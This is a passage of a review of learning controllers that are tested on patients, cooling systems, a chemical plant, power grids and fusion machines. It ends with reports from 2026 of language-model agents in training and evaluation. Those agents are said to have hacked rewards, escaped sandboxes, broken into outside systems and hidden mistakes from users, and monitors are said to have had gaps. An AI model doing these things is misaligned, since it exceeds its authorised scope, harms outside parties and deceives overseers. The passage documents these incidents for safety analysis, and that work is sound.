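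A constraint can enforce the limit more strictly. *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022) searches for a patient's insulin dose with Gaussian processes, the statistical models that SafeOpt uses. It adds a barrier to the estimated cost of each dose. In its simplest form, the barrier is $-\tau\ln m$, where the margin $m$ is how far the low end of the predicted blood sugar range is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 70 mg/dL and the low ends for 4, 5 and 6 units are 110, 80 and 60. Going from 4 to 5 units cuts the margin from 40 to 10, which adds $1.4\tau$ to the cost. The program can't choose 6 units because the low end is below the limit. As the search continues, $\tau$ shrinks, so the program can come closer to the limit without crossing it.

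The barrier works only if the predicted range is right. Like SafeOpt, the search also needs a safe starting dose and can't reach safe doses that lie beyond unsafe ones.

### A finished insulin policy in 16 patients

Wang and colleagues tested their policy in stages before treating anyone with it. In one stage, an expert panel set reference doses for 40 past patients. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones.

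The trial enrolled 16 inpatients in Shanghai and treated each for up to five days. The program could recommend doses from 1 to 40 units, a range too wide to protect a patient who needs 6. Patients relied for protection on the physician in charge, who confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Physicians accepted 90.2% of the recommendations, so the results reflect their judgement as well as the program's recommendations.

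| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick tests | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |

No patient had a severe low, defined in the trial as a reading below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. But with only 16 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

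The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the program caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming, based on earlier patients, that doctors' own adjustments would lower mean glucose by about 45 mg/dL, and it fell by 45 mg/dL in the trial. The program may have done as well as doctors usually do and saved them time, which would still be useful.

Wang and colleagues name only one version of the program and report no update during the trial, so the policy seems to have been frozen. The patients ate standard hospital meals. At home, where meals vary and no doctor approves each dose, the same policy would need another safeguard.

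### Sedation by a fixed policy

*Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that controlled the infusion of propofol, a drug that causes unconsciousness, in 15 healthy volunteers. The program set the dose every five seconds, too often for a doctor to approve each one. It used the bispectral index, which summarises brain activity on a scale from 0 (no electrical activity) to 100 (awake), and had to hold each volunteer at 40 and at 60, in random order, for about half an hour each.

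Moore and colleagues expected an agent's dosing decisions to be "arbitrarily poor" early in training, so they trained the policy on a simulated patient. Training took 50 million sessions, which ran in about a week on a desktop computer but would have lasted about 7,900 years in real time. They then tested the policy on 1,000 varied virtual patients before using it on the first volunteer.

The reward was the negative of the distance from the target index, with no separate penalty for an overdose. Each five-second step multiplied the weight of later rewards by 0.69. Propofol has its strongest effect about 2.7 minutes after infusion, and by then a reward counts for about seven millionths of its full value. The harm from a large dose could therefore hardly influence the choice of that dose, so the policy had to rely on which way the index was moving.

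The program could also choose from only 15 infusion rates, from 0 to 6 ml a minute. The highest rate delivers 5 mg in five seconds, so one bad choice can do little harm. But choosing that rate 12 times in a row delivers 60 mg, and high doses depress breathing and circulation. The volunteers lay in an operating room, where the clinical team monitored their vital signs throughout.

In their summary, Moore and colleagues report a median of 85.5% of the time within 5 points of the target, above the goal of 80%. But the individual results in the same paper have a median of 76%, below the goal, and they don't explain the difference. Control was better at the lighter level in both sets of figures.

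When the target index rose from 40 to 60, five of eight volunteers seemed to fall naturally asleep as the drug wore off, a situation the simulator had left out. In one case, the program correctly stopped the infusion, but the index stayed near 40 for ten minutes, until a clinician intervened by speaking to the volunteer and shaking his or her shoulder. A falsely high reading would be more dangerous, because the program would give more propofol. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the program couldn't reliably handle a long loss of the signal.

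The policy stayed fixed during the study. Moore and colleagues considered online learning, but preferred a fixed policy when seeking ethics approval because it is easier to show that a system is safe if its behaviour doesn't change. Earlier pilot sessions with volunteers had revealed unwanted oscillations, so the developers changed how the program processed the signal between sessions, before the main study.

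### Stimulation settings learned on the patient

Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord can help some paralysed people recover movement. The best setting differs from person to person. If each of 32 contacts on an electrode can be positive, negative or off, there are about 1.9 quadrillion patterns to choose from.

In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm called StageOpt to search for good stimulation patterns directly on a patient. StageOpt extends SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its model predicts to be safe. It first explores how far the safe region extends, then searches that region for the best setting. Researchers can check only whether a stimulus is comfortable during the first stage and measure its benefit later.

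The patient, whose arms and legs were paralysed, completed 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. The StageOpt algorithm chose the electrode patterns, while the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes themselves. According to Sui and colleagues, StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

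This is one of the clearest cases of safe exploration on a person, but it involved only one patient. An unsafe pattern could cause pain or set back rehabilitation. Those harms are serious enough to avoid, but the researchers would usually have a chance to stop. The method also assumed that the patient's response wouldn't change. It might change over ten weeks of successful therapy, so a pattern that was comfortable in the first week might not be in the tenth.

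*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later experiment that combined the algorithm with several simple safeguards. The researchers limited the number of positive and negative contacts based on clinical experience. Therapists supervised, and each stimulus lasted only 800 milliseconds, or eight pulses, so any discomfort was brief. The patient and the therapists then rated the stimulus for safety. The algorithm used their ratings to choose the next one, which made it less likely to try stimuli similar to those that had been uncomfortable.

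Deep brain stimulation could carry greater risk because it uses electrodes inside the skull, where a harmful stimulus can affect the brain directly. Moore and colleagues cite a 2008 project on this treatment for epilepsy, but the project used data already collected from patients and did not control anyone's treatment.

### Learning when to send a message

Many health care trials of online learning involve sending people messages. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, list earlier trials on exercise, weight loss, medication, pain, cannabis use and smoking. Their own trial, Oralytics, enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, a program decided whether to send each participant a phone prompt encouraging good tooth brushing. Sensors in an electric toothbrush measured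 their brushing.

The program updated its policy every Sunday with data from all participants. It decided at random whether to send a message, with a higher probability when it expected the message to help. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that a pilot with ten people preceded the trial. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that, before the pilot, the designers had records of 32 users' brushing over 28 days. No one in that earlier study had received a message, so the program had to send messages to learn their effects.

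A badly timed phone prompt annoys the recipient or teaches them to ignore their phone. The designers allowed at most two prompts a day and adjusted the reward for a prompt's effect on later behaviour. This adjustment is close to a penalty, which is enough here because badly timed prompts early in training injure nobody.

The backup plan shows that the designers had little to fear from a wrong action. If the program couldn't work out a schedule, it sent or withheld each prompt with equal probability. Choosing insulin doses at random after a software fault would be indefensible. The program failed to produce a schedule three times during the trial, affecting one, one and five participants. When the whole service went down, phones used the last schedule they had received.

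Trella and colleagues then checked whether the program had learned anything. They built a simulation from the usable data of 72 participants, removed the benefit of prompts in one situation at a time, and reran the trial 500 times. The program had learned that prompts helped in the evening if a person brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit in a similar morning situation was probably due to chance. A second phase, a randomised trial, was due to start in spring 2025.

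Messages about medication matter more, since a missed pill can affect someone's health. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes the REINFORCE trial, which used electronic pill bottles to measure whether personalised texts helped people take their medicines. A useless text, however, doesn't change the patient's prescription or pills. In this field, small samples are a bigger obstacle than safety. The trial's designers planned to detect a 10% difference in adherence, but the participants varied more than they had expected.

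### How doctors limit harm when they raise a dose

Doctors have long had to test drugs on people to learn which doses are dangerous. In early cancer trials, the classic method is the "3+3" rule. The researchers fix a series of doses in advance and give a low one to three patients. If none has severe side effects, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has severe side effects. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the researchers stop raising it.

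If a fraction $p$ of patients would have severe side effects at a given dose, the probability of moving to a higher one is

$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2\cdot(1-p)^3$$

The first term covers no cases among three patients, and the second covers one case among the first three and none among the next three.

| True rate of severe side effects | Chance of raising the dose | Expected cases at this dose |
|---|---|---|
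| 5% | 97% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 49% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 17% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 3% | 2.5 |

This rule limits how many people can be hurt before the researchers stop. At most four patients can have severe side effects while the researchers decide whether to go above a given dose. The rule doesn't prevent the first injury, and it may let the dose rise even when the current one harms half of those who take it. Patients with advanced cancer and few other options may accept those odds, but people with a treatable condition usually would not.

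Like a dose-escalation trial, StageOpt widens its range, but it is used on the same person hundreds of times, whereas a dose-escalation trial can give each dose to new patients. StageOpt therefore needs a prediction of safety before each test, as well as a rule for stopping after harm.

A company could apply the 3+3 rule to new versions of an insulin policy by treating each version as a dose level. This would catch a disastrous update, but a version that caused severe low blood sugar in 5% of patients would pass 97% of the time. The rule works best for common harms that appear soon after treatment, and a short trial could miss rare overnight lows.

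### Why the dose limit belongs outside the learner

The studies in people follow a pattern that fits the idea that exploration matters more than the sector.

| Study | What the program could choose | Learned on people? | Likely harm from a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 40 units of insulin, subject to approval | No | Severe low blood sugar |
| Moore and colleagues | 0 to 6 ml of propofol a minute | No | Sedation deep enough to slow breathing |
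| Sui and colleagues | Electrode patterns predicted to be safe | Yes | Pain or a setback in rehabilitation |
| Trella and colleagues | Prompt or no prompt, twice a day | Yes | An ignored message |

Both programs that controlled a dangerous drug had stopped learning before they treated anyone. No study in the table tests a program that experiments with such a drug on a patient, so the case for hard limits depends on the harm a single dose can do. Insulin, sedatives and vasopressors can injure a patient before the program receives the feedback it would learn from, so they need limits from the first dose.

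A doctor has to set the limit on insulin doses for each patient, with a margin for error, because a single cap low enough for a small child would leave many adults undertreated. Suppose a patient's glucose is 130 mg/dL and must not fall below 54, and no earlier insulin is still active. The largest permissible dose is 1.9 units for an adult whose glucose falls by 40 per unit, but only 0.5 units for a small child whose glucose falls by 150 per unit.

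The total dose over time also needs a limit. A pump limited to 0.5 units every five minutes can still deliver 6 units in an hour, enough to lower the adult's glucose by 240 mg/dL. A cap on the hourly total prevents this. Moore's infusion limit also didn't cap the total, so the clinicians in the room had to guard against excessive doses.

Both caps are explicit constraints, so the pump's software can enforce them exactly. If the learner enforced them, it would use the same estimate of the patient's sensitivity to choose the dose and to judge whether it was safe, so one error could lead it to choose an unsafe dose and judge it safe. A reward like the one in the insulin trial would not reliably correct that error. An ethics committee can also check a number in a pump's settings much more easily than the behaviour of a neural network that changes every night.

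An upper limit on the dose is enough only where a low dose is safe for a while. An adult with type 2 diabetes can usually tolerate a few hours of high glucose, but a surgical patient given too little propofol may wake during the operation. In septic shock, too little vasopressor can be as deadly as too much, so a program would need a lower limit too, and the two limits would probably form a narrow range around the dose the doctor would have given. The program could make small adjustments within that range, but it could not test a treatment that differs from current practice as much as the one the AI Clinician recommended.

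## Operating records from cooling systems, chemical plants, power grids and fusion

There is good evidence that a program can learn in service on cooling systems. The case is much weaker for chemical plants and power grids, and weaker still for fusion experiments, which last only seconds. Cooling systems, chemical plants and power grids all seem ideal for learning in service because they run day and night, which produces new data every day, and most already have a working controller that can take over if something goes wrong. Some are also hard to simulate, which is another reason to learn on the real system.

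### Random settings in a live data centre

In a data centre, air-handling units cool the hot air from the servers with chilled water and blow it back into the aisles. If the aisles get too warm, the servers slow down or are damaged. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a Google program learned to run dozens of these units on a working server floor.

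The program controlled each unit's fan speed and the valve that lets in chilled water. For three hours it changed both at random every 30 seconds, according to this rule:

$$u_{t+1}=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t)\big),\qquad v_t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

Here $u_t$ is the current setting and $v_t$ is a random change of at most $\Delta$. The engineers used records of earlier operation to help choose a safe range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$. They capped the change per step because large jumps may wear out the equipment. If a fan can run at 40% to 80% and change by at most 2 percentage points per step, it needs at least ten steps, or five minutes, to go from 60% to 80%.

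Software can enforce both limits exactly, but neither directly limits temperature. So the servers were safe only if every combination of settings within the range kept them cool enough. Where no records exist, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually, much as SafeOpt does.

The program then used the data to fit a linear model of the floor. At each step it planned ahead with this model and carried out only the first action of the best plan. The settings still had hard limits, but the temperature had only a penalty for straying from its target.

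Exploration produced better data than ordinary operation. Lazic and colleagues let three versions of the model control the floor's cooling for about a day each, then compared a cost index for fan power and water at times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. The index was 110 for the model trained on three hours of random settings. A model trained on a week of ordinary records had 56 times as much data, but its index was 118 because the old controllers had hardly varied their settings. The index was 140 for a third model, trained on three hours in which the program always chose the settings it predicted would be best. Conditions differed somewhat between the runs.

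Lazic and colleagues estimate that their method could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. Temperatures stayed near their targets most of the time, but the paper doesn't include a count of violations.

### From recommendations to direct control

Google was also automating the cooling of whole data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a program that Google and its sister company DeepMind built in 2016 to recommend settings. Managers decided whether to follow the advice. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the resulting savings at around 40% of the energy used for cooling. In August 2018, Google announced that the program was controlling the cooling at several data centres by itself. It chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control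 system checked them before using them, according to Google staff quoted in CFOtech's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres*.

It isn't certain that this program used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source that rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) provide partial evidence in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a reinforcement learning system for commercial buildings and say that its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. But this doesn't show that the data-centre program tried exploratory actions on live equipment.

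### Learning in service in two buildings

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested a reinforcement learning system for commercial buildings on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system controlled the chiller plant, which produces cold water for air conditioning. Each test lasted three months, with the learned policy and Trane's rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days.

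Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. Those records were of little use because the controller left many settings unchanged. A model trained on them could predict energy use from the weather and the building's load without using the settings it was meant to help choose. They eventually trained only on data from the learned policy, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller.

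The policy made a decision every five minutes. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings and used ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the effect on each limit. It then discarded every combination $a$ that failed this test:

$$\mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a measured quantity such as water temperature, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of the ten predictions, and $u$ is the limit. If the limit is 45 °F, a combination with a prediction of 44.2 passes if the spread is 0.5 but fails if it is 1. This margin is thin, because if the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with spread $\sigma_c$, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six.

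The policy usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of decisions, it explored by choosing at random, favoring combinations that looked promising and uncertain. That is about 14 exploratory actions a day, or up to 650 at each site over the whole test. The developers retrained the networks daily on the new data.

Luo and colleagues explored on the real system. The 59 limits on settings, comparable to a cap on insulin doses, had to hold every time. The 24 limits on measurements, comparable to a limit on glucose, depended on predictions, so the researchers tolerated small violations. They also tried to avoid penalties because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

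The policy broke some of the measurement limits, about as often as the rule-based controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them until the engineers revised the limits. These violations were acceptable because a building that is slightly too warm for 15 minutes is uncomfortable but rarely dangerous.

The old controller served as the backup and took over automatically if a violation exceeded a set tolerance or no permitted combination of actions remained. Staff could also switch the learned policy off. Someone at Trane then had to turn the policy back on by hand. Running out of permitted actions was a real problem because some of the limits contradicted each other.

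The developers also used hand-written rules instead of the learned policy to decide how many chillers to run, because each chiller had to stay on or off for at least two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Changes in equipment over time are a good reason to keep training a policy in service, but they also make training riskier. In one case, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F, and a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in that pipe. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would give 47 °F in the pipe and exceed the limit until the policy adapted.

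The learned policy saved about 9% of the energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use complex. The savings grew during the test, but Luo and colleagues can't say whether learning, software fixes or cooler weather caused the increase. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

### A production data centre without exploration

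In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without any exploration, using 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They then ran it there for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator at first let it control only four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them.

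Zhan and colleagues report that the aisles supplying cold air to the servers never exceeded their 25 °C limit, and that the air-cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption. The 21% figure compares a single day in November with a few hours in May. Over six days in September, the saving was 16% in both rooms. These figures exclude the plant that chills the water. The air-cooling units in the first room used only about 25 kW, so even a 21% saving there is about 5 kW.

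A record of no violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out rare violations. If violations occur at random, the 95% upper bound on their rate is one every 670 hours, or 13 a year. Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the work, employs some of the paper's authors.

The temperature limit was a penalty in the reward rather than a hard constraint. For each sensor, the penalty was proportional to

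$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the threshold. It is 0.05 when the aisle is 3 °C below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.1 when it is 2 °C above. The program can therefore learn that an aisle is getting too warm from records in which no aisle ever overheated. Training also kept the policy close to actions in the records and used a physical symmetry to help it generalise beyond them.

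The final command was the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. If the policy's output for a fan jumped from 50% to 100% and stayed there, the fan would run at 60% at first and reach 100% after 20 minutes. This reduces the effect of a single bad output but slows the response to a real emergency.

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small test system with 22 servers, because failures were unacceptable in the data centre. Two other reinforcement learning methods used less energy but often let the aisles exceed the test's 22 °C limit. The new method kept the aisles below the limit throughout. Making the temperature penalty five or ten times larger did not change this and had little effect on the method's energy use.

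The table compares the three deployments that report their methods in detail.

| Study | Where the policy learned | Time in control | Saving | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | On the live server floor | About a day per version | About 9% of floor cooling costs (estimate) | No count |
| Luo and colleagues | On the live chiller plants | Alternate days for 3 months at each site | 9% and 13% of energy | Some, about as often as the old controller |
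| Zhan and colleagues | From records | Over 2,000 hours | 14% to 21% of air-unit energy | None reported |

The two earlier projects show that a controller can interact with a real system like this during training, at least where engineers can find a safe range of settings, so Zhan and colleagues go too far in calling it nearly impossible. Other companies still prefer to avoid the risk. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trains in a simulator because a policy from online learning could breach service requirements or overheat the equipment.

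A program that learns to prevent overheating only from penalties would first have to overheat a live server floor. To avoid this, the method in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts by imitating recorded behaviour, then changes each proposed action only as much as needed to keep the temperature safe. It predicts temperatures with a model fitted to records of safe operation, so its predictions about unsafe temperatures are extrapolations.

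### A chemical plant in Japan

A mistake in a chemical plant can ruin a batch or start a fire. In early 2022, a learned policy controlled part of a Japanese plant for 35 consecutive days, according to a joint statement by the chemical company JSR and the automation company Yokogawa (2022). All the results below are the companies' own figures.

The policy controlled two valves on a distillation column, which separates substances by their boiling points. The product was butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. The policy had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and use as much waste heat as possible, while rain and snow changed the outside temperature. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators had set the valves by hand.

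Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the company's engineers trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design data, not on the column itself. They then checked its decisions against past records and live data. Next, operators typed the policy's valve settings into the control system themselves. The policy got direct control only after that step.

The plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The operators could also stop the policy and return to the normal control system. These protections worked independently of the policy, but they were there to prevent accidents. A policy that learned on the column could stay within every interlock and still produce unusable butadiene for weeks.

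The companies say the operators had to do little more than watch, and that all the product met its standards. The operators were nervous at first because the policy moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. During the 35 days, several phoned a manager to ask if they could switch the policy off.

After a maintenance shutdown, the plant started using a new policy in April 2022, which Yokogawa had revised based on the first run and the plant's data. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted the system. Yokogawa reports that the system uses 40% less steam than was previously needed to maintain the liquid level. The policy usually keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff hope to reduce this to 2% with a new version. If the new version doesn't work, they plan to go back to the current one.

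Each policy in this record was fully trained away from the column before it went into service. The record is evidence that a learned policy can run a difficult process for more than a year, but not that a policy could safely learn on the column itself.

### Why grids don't allow trial and error

Suppose three identical power lines supply a city with 180 megawatts (MW). Each can carry 100 MW and normally carries 60 MW. A learner switches one line off to test whether this reduces losses. The other two now carry 90 MW each, so neither is overloaded. But if lightning then disables one of them, the last line has to carry all 180 MW. Its protective equipment disconnects it, and the city loses power.

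Grid operators guard against this by running the network so that it can survive the loss of any single component. An exploratory action can use up that reserve without breaking any limit on the current flows, so a penalty for overloads would not warn the learner. The constraint has to cover the state of the network after each possible failure. A similar problem arises with voltage, because a setting that works under the present load may leave too little support if a generator fails.

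The people who would lose power never agreed to the experiment, and some depend on medical equipment at home. Operators also can't halt a grid until someone fixes the problem, as they can with a robot arm. Even switching some customers off to save the rest of the network is a serious failure.

Operators also have less need to experiment, because they already plan with well-understood equations for power flows. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes learned controllers for voltage and transmission losses that were installed in a control centre in Jiangsu, China. The software exchanged data with the centre's management system every five minutes. The results were calculated from snapshots of the real grid, so they are evidence about the proposed settings but not about exploration on live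 lines.

### Fusion experiments

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas too hot for any solid container. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and ran them on a tokamak in Lausanne without further training. The policies controlled 19 magnetic coils and made 10,000 decisions a second.

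Learning on the tokamak itself would have taken too long. If a policy needed 100,000 attempts and a laboratory could run one every 15 minutes for eight hours a day, training would take 3,125 working days, even without damage to the machine. When a policy loses control, the plasma can hit the wall. A small research tokamak can often survive this, but a power reactor might need long repairs.

A simulator can be built from operating records as well as physical equations. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a model learned from past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The researchers trained a policy on that model to steer the plasma away from a common instability, then tested the policy on the tokamak.

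### Minutes and milliseconds

A tokamak's control policy makes 7,000 decisions in the 0.7 seconds that a person needs to react in the earlier stop-button example, so a human operator is too slow to intervene. Any backup has to be automatic, at least as fast as the policy, and able to end the experiment safely.

A cooling system makes a decision every five minutes, but a server room can overheat before the next one. Suppose a room produces 600 kW of heat and contains 2,000 cubic metres of air, which takes about 2.4 megajoules to warm by 1 °C. If an exploratory action leaves the cooling 5% short, the air warms by 1 °C every 80 seconds, and a room that starts 3 °C below its limit reaches it in four minutes. If the cooling stops completely, the air warms by 1 °C every four seconds. Racks and walls absorb some of the heat, so a real room warms more slowly.

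The backup therefore has minutes to respond only if each action is small. This is why the step limits in Google's experiment mattered, and why a local controller has to monitor the temperature between decisions. Similarly, if a distillation column holds 10 cubic metres of liquid and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.05 cubic metres a minute, the level takes ten minutes to rise by 5%. That gives an operator time to phone a manager, but a fully open valve could leave much less time.

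Power grids have both slow and fast problems. An overloaded line may take minutes to heat up and sag, while protective equipment has to disconnect a short circuit in a fraction of a second. A person could serve as backup for a learner that adjusts slow settings, but could not step in in time for one that controls the fast protection.

Slow systems give a backup more time to act but provide less data. The chiller plants produced about 300 measurements a day, while a tokamak controller makes that many decisions in 0.03 seconds. Delayed effects also make it harder to trace a violation to the action that caused it. Switching off a chiller may look harmless for 15 minutes and leave the building too warm an hour later.

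Building cooling is the best candidate among these systems for learning during operation, because it is hard to simulate, small violations do little harm, and the old controller can usually take over in time. Controllers in data centres can also learn this way within narrow limits, though Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that good operating records may make this unnecessary.

### Missing near misses

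Companies publish successful projects much more often than abandoned ones. If 20 plants try a learned controller, five give up after a scare and only the other 15 publish, the published success rate is 100%. The account of the Japanese plant includes the operators' worried phone calls, but it comes from a company that sells the controller.

A policy can also have zero violations and still need its backup often. Suppose one cooling policy never comes near its temperature limit, and another approaches it every night until the old controller takes over. Neither violates the limit, but the second would be dangerous in a building with a slower backup. Luo and colleagues report that the old controller sometimes took over from their policy, but not how often. Other operators deciding whether to let a program learn on their own equipment would learn much more from the number of takeovers, the cause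 of each and the time left before a violation than from the energy savings.

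## Incident reports from training language-model agents with live tools

In 2026 the language-model developers OpenAI and Anthropic published records of what went wrong and what work they stopped because of it. Comparable records are missing for industrial plants.

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies train agents by reinforcement learning (RL) in environments that combine a task, tools and a grader that calculates the reward. For example, the task might be to repair a faulty program, and the grader might give one point if the repaired program passes a set of tests.

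A bad command ruins only a copy of the program if the agent's tools reach nothing else, but if they also reach the internet, it can damage a computer whose owner never agreed to the experiment. A check before release comes too late to prevent that damage. Judged by the same four questions as the insulin pump, an agent that trains with live tools therefore needs constraints that hold during training, as robots and plants do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so the agent may also be at its least safe during this period.

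The reward can make matters worse by encouraging reward hacking. In the repair task, an agent earns the same point for copying the answers from elsewhere as for fixing the program. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the year's problems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of the connection, in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulated scenarios, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other simulated systems. It did this more than it had before the training, and more than several public models did. Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary set would affect a model. Ordinary sets also have flaws, though. During a month-long freeze on changes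 in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks.

### Which incidents happened in training

Press reports often fail to distinguish training from evaluation, in which a company tests what a model can do, and from internal use, in which its staff work with the model. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it happened during internal testing, and Anthropic also says it happened during an evaluation.

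| Incident | Setting | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed signs of reward hacking, February | Training | Nothing, but it discarded three days of training |
| An OpenAI model acted outside its instructions, reported 20 July | Internal use and an internal evaluation | Internal access to the model |
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Several kinds of research work, including some RL training |
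| Anthropic's Claude models entered real computer systems in three incidents, reported 30 July | Evaluation | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, 20 September | Training | Training of its most capable models |

The July breach still led OpenAI to stop some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports a two-week pause in RL on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company also paused because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while it checked model behaviour and safeguards in smaller-scale training and evaluations.

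On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by then, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

In the clearest case of a model reaching an outside system during training, a model contacted another organisation's chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the months before, models had already broken into outside systems in search of answers to their training tasks, according to media reports summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Training can also go wrong without involving an outside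 system. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists a case in which models in training wrote notes to hide their mistakes from the user.

The breaches the companies have described in most detail happened in evaluations, so the case for limits in training still rests partly on the fact that similar models use similar tools in both settings. It is unclear how many training incidents affected outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that figure doesn't separate training from other settings.

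Nearly all of this evidence is less than a year old and comes from the companies themselves. The Business Times notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. Outside checking has been limited. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

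### A limit without a formula

The constraint is that an agent takes no action outside its authorised scope. This is easy to write as a hard constraint. An unauthorised action has a cost of 1, any other action has a cost of 0, and the highest permitted cost per step is 0. Computing the cost is harder. For a robot's joint, a program only has to compare a measurement with a limit. A firewall can apply a similarly simple check to an agent by blocking every connection that isn't on an approved list. But an agent told to tidy a shared folder needs permission to delete files, and a list of allowed commands doesn't show which files a colleague still wants.

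Developers therefore have to state much of the scope in words. Anthropic asks the organisations that test its models' cyber capabilities to name the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the models were told that they did not have internet access when they did. Anthropic thinks this may have made them less likely to treat the systems they found as real.

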